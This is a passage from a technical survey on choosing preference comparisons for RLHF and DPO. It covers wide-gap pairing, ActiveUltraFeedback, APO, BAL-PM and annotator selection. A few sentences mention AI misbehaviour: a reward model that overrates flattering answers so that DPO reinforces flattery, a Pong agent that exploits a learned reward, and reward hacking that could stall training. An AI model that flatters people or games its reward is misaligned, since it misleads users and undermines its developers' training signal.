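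Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for linear classifiers. Suppose a student classifies 80% of cases correctly and two teachers classify 67% and 60%. Either teacher alone could lead the student astray. If the student moves toward the better teacher's answers and away from the worse one's, the mistakes that the teachers share cancel, and the remaining difference points partly toward the correct classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct classifier. The student can improve if

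$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own error. In the example the cosines are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so the left side is 0.072 and $s$ must be below 0.09. If the errors point in random directions, this happens about 64% of the time with 10 features and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

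Language models' errors probably aren't random in this way. When models are trained on similar text, the better teacher could plausibly share more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does. The condition can then fail no matter how many features there are.

To find out how wide the gap should be, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. GPT-4o rated the models' responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training grew with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the trained model worse than it was before training. In those two runs, DPO lowered the probability of both responses, and Geng and colleagues suspect this hurt the model because both were much better than its own answers.

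### What ActiveUltraFeedback found

Melikidze and colleagues presented ActiveUltraFeedback at ICML 2026. They used 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Each model answered about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The reward model that guided selection had 20 small heads on top of an existing 4-billion-parameter reward model, which was frozen. They retrained the heads after every batch of 64 prompts.

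The judge, Qwen 3 235B, gave each quality a score equal to the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. This distinguished responses that would otherwise both have received a 5. Letting the judge reason before answering made it overconfident, and its agreement with UltraFeedback's existing labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

To test each finished dataset, the researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on it with DPO and averaged the scores on four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following exact instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2. They also trained a new reward model on the dataset from the same starting point and tested it on RewardBench 2. Before training, the benchmark average was 0.506 and the RewardBench 2 score was 0.290.

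The comparison included simpler methods. MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen applies Geng and colleagues' recipe, which always labels Qwen 3 32B's response as preferred to Qwen 3 0.6B's, without using a judge.

| Method | Judge's score, preferred | Judge's score, rejected | Gain, downstream mean | Gain, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
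| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.008 on the downstream mean or 0.02 on RewardBench 2. By that standard, DRTS and DeltaUCB do not differ significantly on the downstream tests, and DeltaQwen is slightly ahead of both. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 over random selection on RewardBench 2 is just below the threshold.

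Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found strong responses and compared them with other strong responses, as intended, so the average gap between paired responses was less than 0.3 points. InfoMax mostly picked small, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict.

The savings in labels are large for DPO. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 DRTS or DeltaUCB pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by any of the dueling-bandit rules. The paper bases its claim of matching other methods with a sixth of the data on this result. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the complete original UltraFeedback dataset, which saved only about a third of the labels.

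AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges chat responses, accounts for 51% of DRTS's gain in the downstream mean and 58% of DeltaUCB's. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. DRTS's gain is still more than twice that of random selection, but DeltaQwen no longer leads.

The headline figures for the new rules are also somewhat lucky. Over five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.114 downstream and +0.277 on RewardBench 2, and DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 and +0.282. Their downstream advantage over random selection remains clear, but their reward-model advantage disappears, since random selection scored +0.278 in its single run. Tuning may explain some of the difference. The researchers tried up to 12 settings for each active rule and kept those that did best on the same benchmarks they report,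 while random selection had none to tune.

The advantage also depends on the training method. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, gained 0.166 from random pairs and 0.181 from DRTS pairs, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between runs. With IPO, another relative of DPO, double Thompson sampling slightly beat random selection, so comparing two strong responses isn't always a mistake. DRTS still reached its best scores with far fewer comparisons under both methods.

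Wide gaps also require some bad responses to choose from. When the researchers limited the pool to its 15 largest models, DRTS's downstream gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With a pool of the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was 0.090. A developer who samples only from a good current policy could easily have too few bad responses as well.

### Why near-tie theory points the other way

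Selecting pairs by Fisher information favours those whose labels the reward model can't predict, and Zhao and Jun's guarantee is about ordering every pair correctly, including the close ones. DRTS picks pairs whose order is almost certain. Estimating the reward's parameters efficiently is a different goal from giving a policy a useful training signal, so the two approaches conflict less than they appear to.

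Which of the four responses to pair depends on whether the labels are meant to move the policy or estimate the reward. At the start of DPO, the policy is the same as the starting model, so its implied reward gap is zero for every pair, and each label pushes the policy toward the chosen response with a strength of 0.5. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer A to D 97% of the time, and the average push in the right direction is $0.97\times0.5-0.03\times0.5$, or 0.47. They prefer A to B only 55% of the time, so most of those labels cancel out and the average push is 0.05, about a ninth as large. The closer pair is better for estimating the reward. For feature differences of equal length, a label on A and B provides 0.248 units of Fisher information, about nine times the 0.028 units from a label on A and D.

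Melikidze and colleagues give a similar explanation, that large gaps provide a less noisy signal. This can't be the full explanation in their experiment, because the judge scored every response once and its scores never contradicted each other. But small differences in those scores may still have little to do with quality, and a policy trained on thousands of them would then learn the judge's quirks.

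They tested neither D-optimal design nor Zhao and Jun's rule, and InfoMax selects uncertain pairs, not close ones, so their results don't count against near-tie theory as such. A simpler explanation for the poor reward models from double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB is that these rules compare close pairs only among strong responses, so the reward model trains on few bad answers. DeltaQwen's reward model, which did worst, was trained on responses from the same two models for every prompt and could have learned to recognize those models instead of judging quality.

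Other work on DPO mostly supports wide gaps, within limits. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues from theory that large reward margins speed up training, provided the policy's probabilities favour the same response as the rewards. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and found that training on pairs with small margins worked poorly. Results were best when the rejected response scored about two standard deviations below the mean reward, not when it was the lowest-scoring one. This fits the results for MaxMin, which had the widest gap in the comparison and did no better than DRTS.

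*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by difficulty, using the gap in the policy's implied rewards. This gap differs from the gap in quality, because the policy can assign equal probability to two responses even when one is much worse. Such a pair has a clear label, and the policy can still learn a lot from it.

It is unclear whether labels on wide-gap pairs are worth paying for. If the reward model gives A a 97% chance of beating D, a developer could use its prediction as the label for free. Geng and colleagues ran a similar test, using a rule that prefers the larger model's response. GPT-4o's labels matched the rule's on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing the rule's labels with GPT-4o's lowered the average from 63.4 to 62.9. Melikidze and colleagues don't report what happens when a policy trains on DRTS's pairs with predicted labels. Much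 of the benefit they found may come from the choice of responses, with the judge's verdicts adding little. DeltaQwen's result is consistent with this, since it got the highest downstream mean without any verdicts.

### What wide gaps don't teach

The model that learned to write 81 headings was trained only on comparisons in which 3 headings were preferred to 2, so nothing in its data showed when to stop adding them. A comparison between 6 headings and 30 would have, but that requires a different kind of pair, in which both responses have at least as many headings as the model already writes.

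Very unequal responses also tend to differ in many ways at once. If a 671-billion-parameter model's answer beats a 0.5-billion-parameter model's, the label doesn't show whether accuracy, fluency or layout decided it. DRTS and DeltaUCB, which did so well on AlpacaEval 2, did no better than random selection on IFEval, where success depends on details such as the exact format. Over five seeds, DRTS improved the IFEval score by 0.025 and DeltaUCB by 0.017, while random selection improved it by 0.028 in its one run.

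*What Matters in Data for DPO?* warns that a dataset without high-reward responses may not determine the reward for such responses. DRTS includes strong responses but compares them with weak ones. Learning that A and B both beat D doesn't show whether A is better than B. The order of A and B has little effect on the average reward, since choosing B instead of A loses only 0.2 points, but it can have a large effect on the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy gives A 7.4 times as often as B.

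The most serious weakness concerns responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose A is a flattering answer that the reward model scores at 2 but whose true reward is 0. DRTS will usually pick A as the strong response and pair it with D, whose reward is −1.5. A consistent judge still prefers A, so the label confirms the reward model's mistake and DPO makes flattery more likely. MaxMinLCB pairs A with B, and the judge prefers B. Noisier labels would give some warning under DRTS, because annotators following the Bradley-Terry model would prefer D in about 18 of 100 such pairs, while the reward model predicts 3. But a developer who uses DRTS with a consistent judge should spend part of the budget on comparing the top-rated responses with each other, because flattery of this kind would lose those comparisons.

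## Choosing prompts and annotators

A rule that picks the best pair of responses for each prompt can still waste labels if the prompts are alike. If nine out of ten prompts ask for a routine email, about nine out of ten labels will go to pairs of emails.

### Routine and rare prompts

Take a developer who can afford 1,000 labels and has a pool of 900 routine prompts and 100 medical ones. The quality of routine answers depends on one feature and the quality of medical answers on another. Each label gives 0.2 units of Fisher information about the feature it tests, and the standard error of a feature's weight is one divided by the square root of its total information. Uniform sampling labels about 900 routine pairs and 100 medical ones, as in the first row:

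| Routine labels | Medical labels | Standard error, routine | Standard error, medical | Squared error, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 0.075 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| 750 | 250 | 0.082 | 0.141 | 0.008 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

An equal split more than halves the error on medical prompts and raises the error on routine ones by a third. But the average squared error over the whole pool is the same as with uniform sampling, because routine prompts are nine times as common. Giving medical prompts 250 labels minimizes this average.

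The best split therefore depends on the developer's goal. An equal split suits a developer who wants to limit the largest error on any kind of prompt, perhaps because bad medical advice does more harm than a clumsy email. D-optimal design would also produce an equal split, because the determinant does not depend on how common each kind of prompt is.

### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, argue that uniform sampling can get a rare prompt completely wrong. In their example there are $N$ prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by $\alpha/2$. The true weights on two features are $0.50\alpha$ and $0.87\alpha$. All the prompts except one test only the first feature:

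| | Difference in features | True reward gap | Gap learned from common prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common prompts | (1, 0) | $\alpha/2$ | $\alpha$ |
| Rare prompt | (−0.50, 0.87) | $\alpha/2$ | $-\alpha/2$ |

If every label comes from a common prompt and favours the better response, the best fit puts all the weight on the first feature. The resulting policy picks the worse response to the rare prompt and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward. Das and colleagues set $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, so that annotators almost never make mistakes, and show that this failure occurs with probability at least $1-2T/N$ after $T$ labels. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, the probability is at least 98% and the loss is 11.5 points of reward.

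Their alternative, Active Preference Optimization (APO), chooses the prompt as well as the pair:

1. For each prompt, find the pair whose estimated reward gap is most uncertain given the labels so far.
2. Among all prompts, send the most uncertain of these pairs to an annotator.
3. Update the reward model and repeat.

In the example, a label on a common prompt teaches the model nothing about the second feature, so APO reaches the rare prompt by its second label at the latest. In general, its shortfall on the worst prompt is at most proportional to

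$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the weights. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\kappa$ is $1/\sigma'$ at the largest reward gap the model allows, which is about 150 for a gap of 5. The bound assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward that is a weighted sum of known, fixed features, and limits on the size of the features and weights.

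The contrast between a constant shortfall and one that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ is less sharp than it sounds. The result for uniform sampling holds only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. Das and colleagues acknowledge that with more labels than prompts, a developer could label every prompt. They also measure performance on the worst prompt, whereas a loss of 11.5 on one prompt in 100,000 lowers the average reward by only about 0.0001. APO does solve the example, but its general guarantee doesn't prove this, because $\kappa$ is about 10 billion here and the bound stays above 11.5 until there are at least hundreds of millions of labels.

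The version of APO that Das and colleagues tested selects pairs in batches and leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$. With GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. With Gemma 2B and prompts from HH-RLHF, the APO policy beat a policy trained on random comparisons 60% of the time. But for the Gemma test they included extra close pairs in the training data, and they expected random sampling to do badly in that setting.

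### BAL-PM: spreading labels across prompts

A rule that selects only by uncertainty tends to fill a batch with near-duplicates, because the scores don't change until the reward model is retrained. If uncertainty is highest for prompts about tax treaties, the whole batch can be about them, even though one label might remove most of that uncertainty.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, saw this happen on a dataset of Reddit summaries, which has several pairs for each of about 14,000 posts. When they selected pairs by expected information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Their method, BAL-PM, instead picks the pair with the highest value of

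$$U(x,y_1,y_2) + \gamma\,H(X\cup\{x\})$$

$U$ is the expected information gain, estimated with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model. $H$ is the entropy of the selected prompts $X$ with the new prompt $x$ added, which here measures how spread out they are in the embedding space. The developer chooses the weight $\gamma$.

The usual way to estimate this entropy is from the distance between each selected prompt and its nearest neighbours among the others. Prompts that are far apart give a high entropy. Early on, however, there are so few selected prompts that a crowded part of the pool can look empty just because nobody has labelled anything there. BAL-PM therefore measures crowding in the whole pool and counts the selected prompts separately. Dropping the parts that are the same for every candidate leaves

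$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)$$

where $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the pool and selected data combined, $n(x)$ is the number of selected prompts within that neighbour's distance, and $d$ is now the number of dimensions in the embedding. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm.

For example, suppose an embedding has two dimensions, and $D$ is 0.5 for a routine prompt and 2 for a medical one. With no selected neighbours, the routine prompt scores −0.40 and the medical one 0.98. The medical prompt's score falls to 0.48 with one selected neighbour and 0.23 with two. BAL-PM updates these counts after every pick, even within a batch. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, which makes each deduction much smaller, so the results can depend heavily on $\gamma$.

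In 2024 experiments by Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer human labels than random sampling to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on summaries of news articles, which weren't in the training data. With language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on Reddit was 31% to 33%. Choosing comparisons by information gain alone did no better than random sampling on the Reddit test.

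Part of this saving may come from avoiding repeated selection of the same post, which a developer could also do by limiting the number of pairs per prompt. The researchers didn't train a policy on the selected data. They also warn that nonsensical prompts may get high entropy scores if they are scattered through the embedding space, because the entropy term rewards unusual prompts whether or not they matter.

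### Choosing prompts by their best response

APO can select a prompt because the comparison between two bad responses is uncertain. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) instead selects prompts where the value of the best response is uncertain. It measures a response's value by its Borda score, the probability that it beats a randomly chosen response to the same prompt.

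Their rule scores each prompt by taking the highest upper bound on any response's Borda score and subtracting the highest lower bound. If one response's score lies between 40% and 90% and another's between 55% and 60%, the prompt scores 35 points (90 minus 55). The rule picks the prompt with the largest difference and compares the response with the highest upper bound to a random one. For language models, the random response comes from the starting model, since a random string of words would always lose.

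Mehta and colleagues prove a worst-prompt bound that also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a linear model, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the reward and the Borda score are smooth functions of the same kind. Das and colleagues object that this assumption generally fails under the Bradley-Terry model, and that a random opponent may be so weak that the label is uninformative. In Mehta and colleagues' tests with three language models and four datasets, policies trained on the selected prompts usually outperformed policies trained on uniformly sampled ones, especially late in training. They call these results somewhat noisy because they could do only a few repeated runs.

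### What a particular annotator's label is worth

So far, every label has been worth the same whoever gives it, but annotators differ in expertise, attention and cost. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that annotators and researchers in early RLHF projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A common model gives each annotator a reliability $b$ and sets the chance of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

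$$\sigma\big(b\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

An annotator with $b=0$ chooses at random, and one with a very high $b$ almost always picks the response with the higher reward. Freedman and colleagues give each annotator a price and plan several steps ahead, so that the system asks an expensive expert only when the answer is worth the cost. They tested this method on recommending research papers and evaluating vaccines, not on language models.

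The most reliable annotator doesn't always give the most informative label. The Fisher information from a label is proportional to $b^2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now that annotator's chance of picking the first response. For a pair with a reward gap of 2:

| Reliability $b$ | Chance of picking the better response | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 0.022 |

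The annotator with $b=3$ would give the same answer whether the gap were 3 or 4, so the label gives little information about the gap's size. But for a tied pair, that annotator's label gives 36 times as much information as a label from the annotator with $b=0.5$. A developer using this model should therefore give close pairs to the most reliable annotators and can give clearer pairs to less reliable ones.

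*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) proves that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative, and suggests that lawyers shouldn't be the only people who judge legal answers. The proof doesn't fully support that advice, because it assumes that a non-lawyer's errors are random. If people without legal training consistently prefer confident but wrong answers, their labels will bias the reward model toward those answers.

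### Choosing comparisons and annotators together

Liu and colleagues use D-optimal design to choose a comparison and an annotator at the same time. They let reliability vary by topic, so someone can be dependable on music and careless on economics. For a comparison with feature difference $z$, the label multiplies the determinant of the information matrix $\mathcal{I}$ by

$$1 + b^2p(1-p)\;z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$$

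The method picks the comparison and annotator with the largest value, collects the label, updates the reward model and repeats. The term $z^\top\mathcal{I}^{-1}z$ favours comparisons that test something new, and $b^2p(1-p)$ matches each comparison to an annotator. If the reward is linear in fixed features and the developer knows every annotator's reliability, then with enough labels the method reaches the smallest possible determinant for the covariance of the weights.

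In a simulation with five features, 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, the average distance between the estimated and true weights was 3.30 with random selection. Choosing only the annotators reduced it to 2.16, choosing only the comparisons to 1.48, and choosing both to 1.25.

Their test on real data gave a different ranking. PRISM is a public dataset that identifies who judged each response. Liu and colleagues sorted its annotators into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, estimated each group's reliability on each topic, and trained reward models on 5,000 labels. Each reward model then chose among two to four responses to every question. The table gives the average human rating of the responses it chose:

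| Selection method | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| APO | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| Random | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both comparisons and annotators worked best, but it beat random selection by only 1.0 and 0.5 points. Choosing only the comparisons did worse than random selection, and APO did worse still. Redundant batches may partly explain the poor results, since Liu and colleagues take the highest-scoring candidates without updating the scores within a batch. However, the joint method does the same and still came first.

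The joint method had a larger advantage on some outside tests. With batches of 50, it got 90.6% of comparisons right on the easy AlpacaEval part of RewardBench, compared with 79.0% for random selection.

The developer also needs earlier labels to estimate reliability, which adds to the cost. Liu and colleagues make the estimates possible by fixing every group's reliability at 1 on one topic, which assumes all groups are equally reliable on that topic. The method worked well in simulations despite errors in the estimates, but those errors always overstated annotators' reliability.

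### When disagreement looks like unreliability

The reliability model assumes that everyone shares the same reward and differs only in how accurately they follow it, so an annotator with different values looks careless. Suppose 80 out of 100 annotators always prefer blunt advice and 20 always prefer gentle advice. A shared reward will fit the majority, and the other 20 will get a reliability of zero ($b=0$), the lowest the model allows. Their labels then have no information value, so the selection rule stops choosing them.

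With all 100 annotators, blunt advice wins 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. If the minority's share of the labels falls from 20% to 5% and nobody changes their mind, the gap still rises to 2.94.

Freedman and colleagues assume shared values and set aside the problem of combining different ones, which they describe as an open question in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues say the main challenge is deciding whose reward to estimate, such as the average person's, a subgroup's or each individual's. Until a developer decides this, nobody can tell whether an unusual label is an error.

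Other researchers choose annotators for their variety. Van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tried several ways of doing this. One was to ask the annotator who had most often given the rarest label. Another was to ask the available annotator who differed most from the others in the texts they had labeled and the labels they had given. They measured how well a model predicted the labels of the tenth of annotators for whom it was least accurate. Their tasks were to classify single texts, not to compare responses.

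The clearest gains came on a set of 990 chatbot conversations, with an average of 73 safety judgements each. A model trained on every judgement scored 12.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure of classification accuracy, for the worst-served tenth of annotators. Asking one annotator at a time raised this to 16.7 when annotators were chosen at random and to as much as 18.4 when they were chosen for variety, with more than a third fewer judgements. Random choice therefore achieved most of the gain. Choosing the annotators least like the others made the model's predicted mix of labels more accurate for the worst-served tenth but less accurate overall. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that the approach needs a large and varied pool of annotators. On a hate-speech task, the worst-served tenth scored zero under both random and variety-based selection.

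More varied labels don't help much if the reward model averages them into one score. *ACTOR* (2023) describes a classifier that has a separate head for each annotator and chooses both the text to label and the person to label it. This reduced labelling costs while modelling individual views. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) instead describes a model that learns an embedding for each annotator, partly because separate heads work poorly for people who have given only a few labels. Both methods, and any later audit of whose preferences the dataset contains, require a record of who gave each label.

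## Whether active selection beats random selection

Labelling random pairs avoids the computation and engineering that every acquisition rule requires. A fair test uses the same candidate responses, the same number of labels and the same training for both methods. If 16 responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, both the rule and the random control should select from those 120. Otherwise, any improvement may come from something other than the rule, such as responses from a newer policy.

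A selection rule can save more labels when the candidate pairs differ more in how much information they provide. Suppose 90% of the pairs in a pool provide 0.01 units of Fisher information each and the other 10% provide 0.2. A random label provides 0.029 units on average, so a perfect rule would need about a seventh as many labels as random selection. If half the pairs provide 0.15 units and half provide 0.2, a perfect rule would save only one label in eight.

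### Early tests in games and robotics

Researchers tested active selection against random selection before they did so with language models. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They selected the pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. When they tried random pairs instead, with 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, they found that selecting by disagreement had made performance worse on some tasks.

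Collecting labels throughout training had a clearer effect. When all the labels came from clips recorded at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, which led to very long volleys.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) got a better result for active selection in *B-Pref*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, and over ten runs the rules that chose uncertain pairs beat random selection, even though the simulated teacher judged more of those pairs to be ties. Rules that spread the labels over different behaviours did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. In a more recent test on a simulated running robot, *LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large as needed. Clip length mattered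 more than which clips the teacher compared.

### Reward models that pick from 100 responses

For language models, the first strong evidence came from Dwaracherla and colleagues. Without training a policy, they used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring of 100 Gemini Nano responses to each prompt. A simulated annotator then compared that pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response. Random pairs needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind.

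In ActiveUltraFeedback, double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection, but that experiment trained policies with DPO. A reward model used to pick the best of 100 responses must rank the top few correctly, and comparisons between strong responses train it to do this.

The tenfold saving may be an overestimate. Each run trained its reward model on only the latest 3,200 labels and discarded older ones. Double Thompson sampling reached the target at about 3,000 labels, before it had discarded any, while the random run had discarded almost 90% of its labels by the time it reached the target. The random run's model still retained some of what it had learned from the discarded labels, but a developer who had paid for 30,000 labels would keep them all.

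### Separating selection from online training

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a much larger experiment that also trained the policy. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 200,000 training prompts and simulated choices, and compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of responses | Pair labelled | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | After all the labels are in |
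| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Random | Retrained from the start every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 responses | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain pair of 16 responses | After every 64 labels |

The last algorithm picks pairs by infomax, using an epistemic neural network with 100 heads. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000.

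This tenfold gain doesn't measure selection alone, because the offline run differs in several other ways. All its labels are for the starting model's responses. Its policy trains on one random pair per prompt, while the online algorithms also train on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, and do so for additional prompts without labels. The online algorithms also add a small constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, to the training signal for every response. Without it, their online runs improved for a while and then got much worse.

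The online run with random pairs is the proper control because it draws the same number of responses from the current policy and trains in nearly the same way. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each save many labels, but they give a number only for the two together. If online training with random pairs had cut the labels needed by a factor of four, for instance, selection would account for the remaining factor of 2.5. Even this control doesn't completely isolate the value of the labels. The policy trains directly on each labelled pair, so selecting different pairs changes the policy's training examples as well as the reward model's.

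Random pairs can waste labels. In the paper's example, a prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Of the pairs available from 16 responses, the one with the least variance in predicted preference was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which give different answers, so a label would show which was right.

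### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times at one million labels, which means that offline training would need a billion labels to do as well. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each algorithm. The offline curve has to extend 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

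The projection is very sensitive to $b$. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exploration curve's $b$ must be about 2.2 times the offline curve's. With the same gain at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million. The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising toward 100%. Reward hacking or the limits of a 9-billion-parameter model could stop it well before that.

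### The entropy-and-margin rule

Another line of work skips the reward model and selects comparisons for DPO. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, use two measurements that come from the policy itself. The first is the entropy of its responses to a prompt, estimated from $N$ samples:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y_n\mid x)$$

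The second is the margin, the gap between two responses' implied rewards, $|r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)|$. The combined rule works as follows:

1. Draw a large set of prompts and keep those with the highest entropy.
2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt with the current policy.
3. Label the pairs with the widest margins.
4. Train with DPO on all the labels so far, and repeat.

The last selection step in this rule picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently, although researchers often describe the rule as uncertainty-based. Muldrew and colleagues want to find pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly, because DPO makes its largest updates on those. If the margin is 2, the update has a strength of 0.88 when the judge disagrees with the policy and 0.12 when the judge agrees. A pair with no margin always gives 0.5. If the policy gets 30% of the pairs with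 a margin of 2 wrong, their average strength is $0.3\times0.88+0.7\times0.12$, or about 0.35, which is weaker than for a pair with no margin. Wide-margin pairs give stronger updates on average only if the policy gets more than half of them wrong, or if their two responses differ more in ways that affect the gradient.

The entropy step also tends to give higher scores to prompts with longer responses, because the log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens. At one nat per token, a prompt with 200-token answers scores four times as high as one with 50-token answers.

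Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule with GPT-4 as the judge and two models of about 800 million parameters. One model completed film reviews so that they were positive, and the other summarized Reddit posts. The table gives win rates averaged over nine random seeds, against the starting model for reviews and against human-written summaries for Reddit:

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
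|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

On reviews, the combined rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, so it needed about a third fewer labels. With only the first 128 labels, the methods did not clearly differ, which makes sense because every margin is zero at the start of DPO.

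The entropy step seems to add little for the computation it requires. On the summarization task, the combined rule required generating eight responses to each of 8,192 prompts to select 128 pairs, or 512 responses per label. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

### A test with newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger models and more judges. They fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, then trained them with DPO on responses from the current policy. Random selection and the entropy-and-margin rule had the same labelling budget and number of updates. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback. The judges were DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, trained for safety; and three sizes of GPT-5.

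Each judge supplied the labels and also decided how often the trained policy beat its starting model. Over 27 combinations of judge, model and prompts, with three random seeds each, random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10:

| Judge | Combinations | Random higher | Active higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
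| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Oh and colleagues describe the gains from active selection as negligible, and in some of their results it did worse than random selection. With GPT-5-mini as the judge of harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B won 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after training on actively selected ones, with standard deviations of about 1 point. With Qwen2.5-7B and the full GPT-5 as the judge, the win rates were 55% for random selection and 49% for active selection, so training on the actively selected pairs gave no improvement over the starting model.

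The researchers suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need and that training on almost any pair of the policy's own responses helps, which would leave little for a selection rule to improve. They note that they tested only one rule and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

### Fewer collapses

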